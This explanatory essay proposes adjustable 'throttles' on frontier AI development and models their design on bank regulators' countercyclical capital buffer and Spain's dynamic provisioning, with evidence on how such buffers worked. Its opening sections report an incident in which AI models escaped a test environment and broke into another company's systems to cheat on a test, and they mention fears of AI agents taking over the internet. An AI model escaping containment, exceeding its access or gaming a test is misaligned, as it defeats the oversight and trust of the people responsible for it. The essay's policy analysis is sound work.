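# Adjustable limits on the pace of frontier AI development, designed from the practice of bank regulators

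## What is an AI throttle, and why look to bank regulators for its design?

An AI throttle is a legal or agreed limit on the rate of frontier AI development that its operators can tighten or loosen as indicators change. It is one way of pacing AI, which means deliberately choosing how fast capabilities advance rather than stopping them. Pacing became a serious subject of AI policy in 2026, when employees and executives of the leading AI companies began asking for ways to do it. They said much less about how to choose a limit or when to change it. Bank regulators have had to answer both questions because for more than a decade they have run an adjustable requirement called the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks must hold extra capital while credit risk builds up across the financial system, and may draw on it once regulators release the requirement.

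### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 these are the newest models of a few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including models used only internally. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and a company has to divide its supply between paying customers and its own research.

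Capabilities research is work that makes models more capable, including the long training runs that produce a new model, the smaller experiments that come before them, and generating training data. Safety research can use the same chips and many of the same people, so limiting capabilities research doesn't have to leave them idle.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which can then do the same. The worry is that each generation could shorten the work on the next, until progress outruns people's understanding of what they are building. AI models already do some of this work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that models cannot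 yet build their successors without human intervention but could become able to "in the near future" (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). Estimates of when this could happen differ by years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032.

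Proposals to slow this process work in different ways. A pause stops a defined activity until a set date or until somebody decides that it may resume. A fixed threshold restricts only what lies above a set level. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for AI developers, ties a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

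A throttle is a limit that officials can tighten or loosen by degrees as conditions change. One example is a waiting period, a minimum time between finishing a new AI model and using it to help build later models. Officials might set the wait at two weeks in ordinary conditions, lengthen it to two months when progress accelerates, and shorten it again afterwards. A pause would forbid using new models this way altogether, and a fixed threshold would forbid it for any model that scored above a certain mark on a test. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a threshold that officials move every quarter works much like a throttle. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, which is broad enough to cover any of these rules.

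### How pacing became a live question

In the spring of 2026, calls to slow AI down still came mostly from academics, sceptics and local opponents of data centres. The companies changed position within a few months. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, Axios reported. OpenAI then proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* covered both statements. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

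One week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Their only request was that Washington back international work on the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They argued that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also argued that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone.

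The signatories wanted the option to slow down, with a neutral party able to verify that rivals were slowing too. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The first version of the letter had 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.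 He also reproduced a rough count of signatures by company, with shares of staff based on LinkedIn numbers: 546 at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind division (1.9%).

Those numbers are good evidence that senior people at rival companies want a way to slow AI development, but much weaker evidence about when to use it. Mowshowitz thought the wording clever because people could sign without agreeing that the time had come or how bad the danger was. The signatories did disagree about the need to slow down. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether it would ever be necessary, only that there should be a plan for it, while his colleague Leo Gao wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down".

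In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little harm, but he reasoned that a group of more capable AI agents with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

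Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei did not insist on that order.

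He also explained why he had thought a pause pointless when others first proposed one in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He argued that researchers can learn more from current models, and that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time. By this reasoning, delay alone does not protect anyone, and a throttle would fail Amodei's own standard if it slowed development without anyone in particular using the extra time.

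The leaders of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public.

No government is known to have a binding throttle in force as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a working throttle is one Anthropic has set for itself. On 30 November the company said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, and had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the company might lengthen either delay, so both are adjustable, but neither is binding. The Straits Times noted that 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei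 recommends. A company that sets its own limit while its competitors set none has an obvious reason to choose a short delay.

OpenAI's position is looser still. On the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, the company called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Parekh (2026), in the AI industry newsletter *AI*, reports that OpenAI had also paused the training of its most capable models in September, but notes that the company's proposal includes no enforcer, waiting period or role for government.

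Governments have not yet regulated the pace of frontier AI development. As of late November, the US Congress had many proposals but no frontier AI law (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how quickly the next model may follow. Officials came closest to controlling speed in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and then had OpenAI delay the full release of another. Those orders held back products but did not limit research inside the companies. Nolan describes them as having few rules and little transparency, whereas a throttle would move with a published indicator.

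### Stop, slow down adjustably, or set no speed limit

Some people think a throttle is far too weak. In October 2025 a group of AI scientists, public figures and faith leaders called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, applied similar reasoning to the July letter. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures would hold once recursive self-improvement began in earnest. If he is right, a throttle would only delay the disaster.

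In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He and Soares disagree mainly about whether companies can build it safely. Someone who shares Amodei's belief will see extra time as useful because researchers can use it to find a way to do so, while someone who thinks no such solution is within reach will want a halt, however hard it is to enforce.

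Supporters of an adjustable slowdown also have a problem with vagueness. IFP complains that "pacing" could describe almost any policy, and proposes a conditional version. Analysts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Policy would intervene only if a company crossed a threshold, pushing its staff and compute out of that research and into safety work, defences for society or wider use of existing AI. Even with pacing, frontier AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

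Opponents want no speed limit at all. Better AI could bring faster growth and new medicines, and every month of delay postpones them. Axios reported that by July 2026 about 40% of the American stock market's value depended on expectations about AI, and many policymakers fear that slowing American companies would give China the lead. Some opponents also argue against delay on safety grounds. Improve the News Foundation, a publisher of news digests, summarises their case that defenders need hands-on experience with advanced models and that regulation shouldn't come before the technology it governs. A milder position accepts rules that don't limit speed. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light-touch regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, and expects anything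 heavier to face a presidential veto.

Part of this disagreement is about facts, and the evidence has changed. In August 2026, independent benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its newest models were on a steeper trend. IFP cites both. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. This finding covers one company over a short period and does not settle whether the gains will keep compounding, but it makes it hard to maintain that there has been no acceleration at all.

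An adjustable limit is attractive mainly because a government wouldn't have to predict the future of AI correctly now, as it would if it banned frontier development or promised never to restrain it. It could start with almost no restriction and tighten the limit if development accelerated. But this only works if somebody can recognize the signs of acceleration early enough and has the authority to act on them. Bank regulators have been trying to do the same with financial risks since the crisis of 2008.

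### The problem that bank regulators faced

A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital for the risks on its own books. Economists call this microprudential regulation because it aims to keep each firm sound.

A supervisor who examines banks one at a time can miss a danger that comes from what they are all doing at once. Suppose ten banks are lending heavily against houses. At each one, borrowers pay on time, the houses are worth more than the loans, and the bank has enough capital to comfortably cover any losses it has seen in recent years. But the houses are worth that much partly because all ten banks are lending to buyers, and borrowers pay on time partly because they can refinance. When lending slows, house prices fall and all ten banks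 lose money together. Each then protects itself by cutting loans and selling assets, which pushes prices down further.

Macroprudential policy is regulation that targets that shared danger to protect the stability of the whole financial system. The countercyclical buffer is one of its tools. Regulators routinely think in this way. In August 2026, for example, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned finance ministers that investors' growing use of borrowed money was interacting with high share prices, concentrated markets and optimism about AI. He was concerned that the combination could make a fall in the markets worse (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

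The idea of applying this to AI predates the argument about pacing. In *The AI power paradox* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed "technoprudentialism", with a mandate to identify and reduce AI's risks to global stability without choking off innovation. They modelled it on the macroprudential role of bodies such as the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) turned the comparison into a design in which safeguards on models that companies use internally tighten as capabilities across the sector grow faster.

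The likeness is clearest in the companies' existing safety policies, which Mehta classes as microprudential. Under such a policy, a company tests its own model and decides whether it is safe enough to use or release. Even if every company did this conscientiously, the frontier as a whole could still move faster than evaluators, defenders and legislators can follow, because each company sets its pace by the others. The companies can also all share the same weaknesses. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on similar models at other companies before anyone's internal review has caught up.

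Amodei also borrows from banking, citing the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent for his embedded evaluators. Such supervisors can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but somebody still has to set the limit and decide each quarter whether to change it. The countercyclical buffer was designed for that kind of decision. Officials in many countries have had to choose an indicator, use it to guide a requirement, and publicly explain any departures from it. They have done this long enough to have made some mistakes that others can learn from.

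## How does a countercyclical buffer turn a credit indicator into a requirement?

The countercyclical buffer starts from a single published number, which measures how far a country's private debt, relative to the size of its economy, has risen above its long-run trend. A short formula converts that number into a suggested capital requirement, and officials then decide whether to follow it. The method comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees common standards that each member country then writes into its own rules.

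### Bank capital and risk-weighted assets

A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with capital, the owners' money that takes losses first, and partly with money it owes, mostly to depositors and bondholders. The bank has already lent or invested its capital, although people talk about banks "holding" capital as if it were cash in a vault.

Suppose a bank has £210 billion of assets and owes £200 billion. Its capital is the remaining £10 billion. If borrowers default and the assets lose £3 billion of their value, the bank still owes £200 billion, its capital falls to £7 billion, and depositors lose nothing. The bank would owe more than it owned only if losses exceeded £10 billion, and depositors, other creditors or the state would then bear the excess. Capital can absorb losses because the bank never promised its shareholders a fixed repayment.

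Regulators usually compare capital with risk-weighted assets rather than total assets, because a government bond is much less likely to lose value than a loan to a small business. They multiply each asset by a weight that reflects its risk and add up the results. With made-up but plausible weights, the bank's £40 billion of government bonds count at 0%, its £100 billion of mortgages at 30% and its £70 billion of business loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are then £100 billion, and its capital is 10% of that.

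Under the Basel Committee's standards, a bank must always have capital of the safest kind, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The capital conservation buffer is a permanent 2.5% on top of that minimum, and the countercyclical buffer adds between zero and 2.5% more. To avoid restrictions, the bank in the example needs £7 billion of this capital when the countercyclical buffer is at zero and £9.5 billion when it is at 2.5%. The largest banks face further surcharges.

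### From credit data to a suggested rate

Before it chose credit, the Committee looked at how several possible warning signs had behaved around past crises. Share and property prices rose beforehand but started to fall well before banks got into trouble, so a requirement tied to them would have been lifted too early. Low loan losses did not show how extreme a boom was, because losses are low in any good period. Bank profits were a good indicator in the United States and Britain before 2008, and in Spain before its crisis in the early 1990s, but a poor one elsewhere. The ratio of private credit to GDP performed best, because it tended to rise smoothly, and far above its trend, before the most serious crises.

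Officials calculate this ratio every quarter by dividing outstanding private credit by GDP and multiplying by 100. Credit here means all the debt of households and non-financial companies, including bonds and loans from abroad, whoever the lender is. The Basel Committee chose this broad measure mainly because banks can suffer in the collapse of a boom that other lenders financed, and because a narrow measure would encourage banks to move lending to firms it didn't cover. The Committee left out government debt because it tends to fall in good times, which would make a boom in private credit harder to detect.

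A high ratio is not a warning in itself. Credit often grows faster than the economy for decades as a country's financial system develops, so officials compare the ratio with its own long-run trend. They estimate the trend with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If y is the ratio in each quarter t and τ is the trend, the filter finds the values of τ that make this total as small as possible:

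Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The sum on the left grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the sum on the right grows when the trend's slope changes from one quarter to the next. The smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets the weight on the right sum. If λ were zero, the trend would match the data exactly and there would never be a gap. As λ gets very large, the trend approaches a straight line.

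Economists normally use a λ of 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles. The Committee chose 400,000 because credit booms build up over much longer periods, and a more flexible trend would rise with the boom and hide it. This assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, because λ is commonly scaled by the fourth power of the cycle's length, and 1,600 × 4⁴ is about 410,000.

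The filter is also one-sided, meaning that each quarter officials run it only on data up to that quarter and use the last point of the resulting trend line. A two-sided filter also uses later data. It would give a better estimate of the trend in 2006, for example, by taking account of what happened in 2008, but officials setting a requirement in 2006 didn't have that information. When the filter uses only past data, the newest point on the line, which is the one officials need, is also the least certain. Norges Bank (2026), Norway's central bank, publishes gaps from one-sided and two-sided filters on the same chart, together with a version that first extends the data with a forecast.

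The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus the trend, in percentage points. The last step converts it into a buffer rate, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- if the gap is 2 or less, the rate is zero;
- if the gap is between 2 and 10, the rate is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8;
- if the gap is 10 or more, the rate is 2.5%.

A gap of 6 is halfway between the two thresholds, so it gives half the maximum, or 1.25%. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all from lending in that country, this comes to £1.25 billion of extra capital. Between the thresholds, each additional point on the gap adds about £310 million. (A bank that also lends abroad uses a weighted average of the rates in its borrowers' countries.)

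In Britain in the first quarter of 2006, before the financial crisis, private credit was £1,708 billion and annual GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3%. The trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points and the buffer rate would have been about 1.3%. No such buffer existed then, but the Committee later calculated the gap for each quarter. The last column below shows the rate that the formula gives for each of those gaps.

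| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q1 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past banking crises, not from a theory of how much debt an economy can bear. It wanted the lower threshold to be low enough that the gap would cross it at least two or three years before a crisis, since banks would need a year to raise the capital, but high enough that the formula would give zero in normal times. It wanted the upper threshold to be low enough that the buffer would be full before the worst crises.

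By that standard, the formula did well on the most severe crises. The gap averaged 17 in the year before nine of them, including Finland's and Sweden's in 1991 and Ireland's in 2008. It averaged 10 before nine other crises with domestic causes. But it averaged less than 3 before six crises that reached banks mainly through their business abroad, and Germany's gap was about −11 in the year before 2007. The Committee had chosen the thresholds with these same crises in view, so the results show that the formula fits past crises but are weaker evidence that it would signal the next one.

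### What the requirement does to a bank

A bank whose capital falls into the buffer can carry on lending and trading, but it must keep a share of its profits instead of paying them all out as dividends, share buybacks or discretionary staff bonuses. The share rises as the bank's capital falls towards the 4.5% minimum. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* sets out the scale. It treats the countercyclical buffer as an extension of the permanent one and divides the combined range into quarters.

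| Share of profits the bank must keep | Capital ratio, countercyclical buffer at zero | Capital ratio, countercyclical buffer at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5–5.125% | 4.5–5.75% |
| 80% | 5.125–5.75% | 5.75–7.0% |
| 60% | 5.75–6.375% | 7.0–8.25% |
| 40% | 6.375–7.0% | 8.25–9.5% |
| None | above 7.0% | above 9.5% |

In a country where the buffer is 2.5%, the bank with £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%, just clear of the restrictions. If it then loses £2 billion, its ratio drops to 8% and it must keep 60% of its profits, so it can pay out at most £400 million of the next £1 billion it earns. If officials now cut the countercyclical buffer to zero, the top of the restricted range falls to 7%, and the bank is free of the limits again without having raised new money.

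The Committee made the penalty mild because it expected banks to dip into their buffers from time to time and didn't want them to treat the top of the range as a new minimum. A bank may pay out more than the scale allows if it raises the excess from investors. But a bank inside the range that has made no profit can't make any net payout, and supervisors can set a deadline for leaving the range if they suspect a bank of running down its capital just to win business from competitors.

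Even mild limits can have an unwelcome effect, because banks dislike cutting dividends. Schroth (2025), in *Anticipating changes in bank buffer capital requirements*, a staff note for the Bank of Canada, argues that a bank with losses is more likely to reduce its lending than to let its capital ratio fall into the restricted range. Lending less raises the ratio by reducing the bank's risk-weighted assets, but it also makes it harder for businesses to borrow during a downturn. Officials remove the bank's reason to cut lending by lowering the requirement at that point.

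### Surviving the bust comes before damping the boom

The buffer is mainly meant to ensure that banks as a group have enough capital to keep lending when a boom ends badly. This is a more ambitious aim than keeping each bank solvent, which is the purpose of the minimum requirement and the permanent buffer.

The buffer may also slow the boom. Capital costs banks more than deposits do, so a higher requirement should push up the interest rates they charge and reduce demand for loans. The Basel Committee called this a "positive side benefit", secondary to the buffer's main purpose. It also warned officials against using the buffer to manage the business cycle or asset prices, for which governments have other tools.

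An AI throttle would reverse this order, since its main purpose would be to slow development. The countercyclical buffer doesn't cap lending. Even when the rate is at its maximum, a bank can expand as fast as it likes if its owners supply enough of the money. The buffer's inventors didn't count on it to slow anything down, but its method of choosing and changing a setting could work for a stricter limit on AI.

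### A year to tighten, a day to loosen

Officials announce an increase in the buffer up to twelve months before it takes effect, though they may give shorter notice if they think it necessary. The delay lets banks build up capital gradually from their profits, whereas a sudden increase might force them to cut lending. A reduction takes effect immediately, which frees capital for banks to use.

The notice period uses up much of the formula's early warning. If Britain had followed the formula with a full year's notice, the gap would have reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006 and the full 2.5% would have become binding in the third quarter of 2007, just as the crisis began. Delays in publishing the statistics would have made it later still. The Committee recommended that officials review the buffer at least every quarter, partly to reduce the risk that the credit cycle turns before the capital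 is in place.

No formula governs the release. The credit gap would be a bad guide to it. In Britain in early 2009, with the economy shrinking, the gap was almost 24 and the formula still gave the maximum rate. The ratio of credit to GDP had risen because credit kept growing for a while after the crisis started, and then GDP fell. The Committee looked for a better signal but found none that worked every time. In several countries, including Germany and the United States, GDP kept growing for more than a year after the crisis began. Bad loans did reasonably well as a signal, but in some cases they grew too slowly and then stayed high for a long time. Measures of banks' borrowing costs signalled the start of the 2008 crisis perfectly, but the data covered no other crisis. Interest rates on risky corporate bonds gave no warning of America's banking troubles of 1988.

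Officials therefore have to recognise a crisis from whatever evidence they have. If credit growth and risks subside gently, they can lower the buffer in stages. If banks are losing money or markets are seizing up, they should release it at once and say how long they expect the release to last, because a bank that fears the requirement will soon return may hold on to its capital. Banks may use the freed capital as they like, including paying it to shareholders, unless their supervisors judge a payout imprudent and forbid it.

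This timetable suits a danger that peaks when the boom collapses. For AI, the emergency may be a sudden acceleration, and a regulator who had to give a year's notice before tightening the limits could do very little about it.

### Guided discretion

A published indicator suggests a setting for the buffer, and officials decide whether to adopt it and explain why. Economists call this guided discretion. The Committee told officials to calculate the gap by its common method and take it into account, but wrote that the result "does not need to play a dominant role". Officials can also look at property prices, surveys of lenders, borrowers' ability to repay, or anything else that helps them judge whether credit growth is sustainable.

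Regulators have good reasons to depart from the formula. In a recession, the ratio can rise simply because GDP has fallen, and requiring more capital then would make the recession worse. The trend is a statistical line that reacts slowly when the credit cycle turns and doesn't measure how much debt people can afford. The German case also showed that banks can be heading for large losses while credit at home looks subdued.

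In exchange for this freedom, officials should publish the gap regularly, announce and explain every change of rate, and comment on the buffer at least once a year even when they don't change it. They also report each change to the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee and lists every member's current and upcoming rates on its website. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), which restates the guidance, keeps all of this and still refers officials to the 2010 method for calculating the gap.

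Publishing a common number makes it harder for officials to hide inaction. If the formula gives 2% and they leave the rate at zero, banks, journalists and foreign regulators can see the difference and ask about it. But officials can keep the rate at zero even if their explanation is poor, because the Committee left the power to set and enforce the buffer entirely with national authorities.

Openness also helps the banks, because their willingness to lend during a crisis depends partly on what they expect the requirement to be in a year or two. They need some idea of how high it can go, when officials will cut it and how quickly they will raise it again. In Schroth's model of the Canadian economy, a buffer that banks couldn't predict at all would work no better than a fixed requirement, and banks would need around two percentage points more capital in normal times to keep credit equally stable.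 The figure depends on the model, but the reasoning would also apply to AI companies that plan training runs and data centres many months ahead.

Schroth argues that it is enough for regulators to publish the indicators they use, without binding themselves to a formula, because banks can build their own models to anticipate the decision. His simple model roughly reproduced what Canada's regulator did during and after the pandemic, including a cut in its buffer to about 1%.

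### Spain's automatic alternative

In 2000, ten years before the Basel guidance, the Bank of Spain introduced a more mechanical system called dynamic provisioning, which made banks put money aside in good years to cover losses in bad ones. A provision is an amount a bank deducts from its profits to cover loans it expects to go bad. Ordinary provisions are small in a boom, when almost everybody repays, and rise sharply in a recession, even though banks made many of the failing loans during the boom.

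The Spanish rule evened this out. In the version that applied from 2005, a bank's addition to its reserve each year was roughly:

α × growth in loans + (β × total loans − this year's provisions for identified bad loans)

Here β is the average rate of such provisions over a past credit cycle, and α is an allowance for losses likely to be hidden in new lending. The Bank of Spain set both numbers for each of six classes of loan, from nearly riskless to high-risk.

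For example, a bank with a steady €50 billion of loans and a β of 0.8% would make €400 million of provisions in an average year. In a boom year, it identifies only €100 million of bad loans and adds €300 million to the reserve. In a recession, it identifies €900 million, so the formula gives a negative number and the bank takes €500 million out of the reserve, which reduces the fall in its profits.

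Nobody had to announce that a boom was under way or had ended, so banks and ministers had no announcement to lobby against. The reserve began to shrink as soon as bad loans exceeded the average. The rule also used each bank's own loans, whereas the Basel formula uses credit in the whole economy and gives every bank the same rate for its lending in a given country.

Such a rule can prepare banks only for losses like those in the data behind it. If the next bust is much worse, the reserve runs out, and officials have no routine way to ask for more in advance. The Bank of Spain also kept some discretion. It chose the parameters and set upper and lower limits on the size of the reserve, and in late 2008 it reduced the lower limit so that banks could use more of what they had saved.

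The reserves also smoothed Spanish banks' reported profits, and the Basel Committee suspected that this had made those profits less useful as a warning sign. A regulator can unintentionally weaken an indicator by changing how companies behave or report.

### How far countries depart from the formula

At first, most countries that adopted the buffer left it at zero. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, counts some 85 jurisdictions with a framework for the buffer, of which only 17 had a rate above zero when the pandemic began. In many jurisdictions the credit gap had been negative for years, partly because earlier booms had raised the trend.

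More recently, several countries have instead set a rate above what the formula gives. Spain is an extreme case. Its credit gap in 2025 was −26.8, after a long period in which households and companies paid down debt, according to the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2026). The gap would have to rise by almost 29 points before the formula gave a rate above zero. Yet *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus* (Coelho and Restoy, 2024) lists Spain, along with Australia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, among the places where officials have chosen a positive rate without clear signs of a credit boom.

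Funcas finds a similar long correction in the United Kingdom, so the formula gives zero there too. The Bank of England nevertheless aims for a positive neutral rate of around 2% in ordinary conditions, so that it has a buffer to release if an unexpected shock hits. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed this figure in November 2026, when it also proposed reducing other capital requirements. For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all from British lending, a 2% rate requires £2 billion more capital than the formula would.

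According to Coelho and Restoy, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the buffer in two steps. It uses a set of indicators to judge where the economy is in the financial cycle, then checks, partly with an annual stress test, whether banks could withstand a severe shock. The credit gap is at most one of many inputs. A regulator designing an AI limit could learn more from this routine of regular review and public explanation than from the formula, which neither Britain nor Spain follows.

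Canada designed its own adjustable buffer, which applies only to the country's six largest banks and can go up to 4%. The United States kept the standard range, but as of mid-2024 the Federal Reserve had left the rate at zero since introducing the buffer in 2013. The American credit gap was also negative in 2025, so the formula would give a rate of zero too, although the Fed bases its decision on a broader review of asset prices, borrowing and how banks and other firms fund themselves.

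## Have buffers and ceilings on lending growth worked?

Buffers have helped banks keep lending in bad times but have done little to slow lending in good times. That is a problem for anyone designing similar limits on the pace of AI development. Governments have also tried direct limits on how fast banks could grow, notably in Britain in the 1970s and the United States in 1980, and these had more abrupt effects. But in Britain much of the restricted business moved to places the limit didn't cover, and the American government dropped its controls within about four months.

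Buffers are hard to evaluate because officials raise them when lending is growing quickly and release them when it is collapsing. A simple before-and-after comparison could make it look as if high buffers caused booms. The best studies instead compare banks that the same rule affected to different degrees. If a firm borrows from two banks, and only the one that has to hold a lot of extra capital cuts its lending to the firm, the firm's demand for credit can't explain the difference.

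This method shows how much one bank lent relative to another, but not whether total lending changed, because a firm that gets less credit from one bank may get more from another bank.

### Did buffers slow the boom?

Spain's dynamic provisions, which made banks set money aside in good years, offer the most detailed evidence. *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) used the Bank of Spain's register of business loans, which covers nearly every loan above €6,000. It followed more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks a year from 1999 to 2010. To measure how much the new rule affected each bank in 2000, the researchers applied its formula to the loans the bank held at the end of 1998, before it had a reason to rearrange them.

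On average, the rule required new provisions worth 0.26% of a bank's total assets. When two banks lent to the same firm, the one whose required provisions were higher by 0.1% of assets cut its credit commitments to that firm by about 4 percentage points more. These cuts were large for such a small requirement, and banks began making them only when the rule was introduced.

But the effect on firms was small and brief. Two quarters after the starting point, a firm whose banks faced that extra 0.1% had only about 1 percentage point less total credit, and after three quarters there was no detectable difference. Jiménez and colleagues also found no effect on firms' assets, employment or survival. Firms had apparently turned to other banks or lenders, and the researchers conclude that the provisions "did little to stop the credit boom". When the Bank of Spain changed the formula in 2005, individual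 banks responded in the same way but about half as strongly, and the effect on firms was again negligible.

Spain's boom might have been even bigger without the provisions. The study can't rule this out, because comparing firms with each other would miss an effect that reached all of them equally. Still, if the rule had seriously restricted lending, the firms that depended on the most affected banks should have ended up with less credit.

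In February 2013 Switzerland became the first country to activate the countercyclical buffer, and it applied the buffer only to mortgages on Swiss homes. The rate was 1% from September 2013 and 2% from June 2014. The buffer covered existing mortgages as well as new ones, so a bank with a large mortgage book needed much more capital but couldn't charge borrowers who already had loans for it.

Basten (2020), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, studied the offers that several banks made to the same household. Banks that specialised in mortgages, or had little capital to spare, raised their prices by eight basis points (0.08 percentage points) more than other banks. On a mortgage of 500,000 francs, that is 400 francs a year. Basten found no sign that banks were refusing applicants because of the buffer. The more affected banks then expanded their mortgage lending more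 slowly and built up more capital, which is partly what the regulators wanted. But mortgage growth in the whole market did not slow significantly.

The Swiss buffer also affected loans to businesses, which it didn't cover. *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending* (Auer and Ongena, 2016) ranked banks by the share of their balance sheet made up of risk-weighted home loans. After the government announced the buffer, a bank three-quarters of the way up this ranking increased its business lending by about 18 percentage points more than a bank one-quarter of the way up. It also charged businesses higher interest and fees. The same test showed no such difference for the period when the government had created the legal framework but not yet announced a rate, so banks seem to have reacted to the announced requirement rather than to the government's power to impose one.

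In a later version of the study, Auer, Matyunina and Ongena (2021) found that small and risky firms gained the most from this shift. Auer and Ongena don't regard such a shift as necessarily bad, because more credit for small firms may be welcome. But the Swiss banks stayed within the rules by expanding other activities, so a regulator who wants less total risk has to look at where the restricted activity goes.

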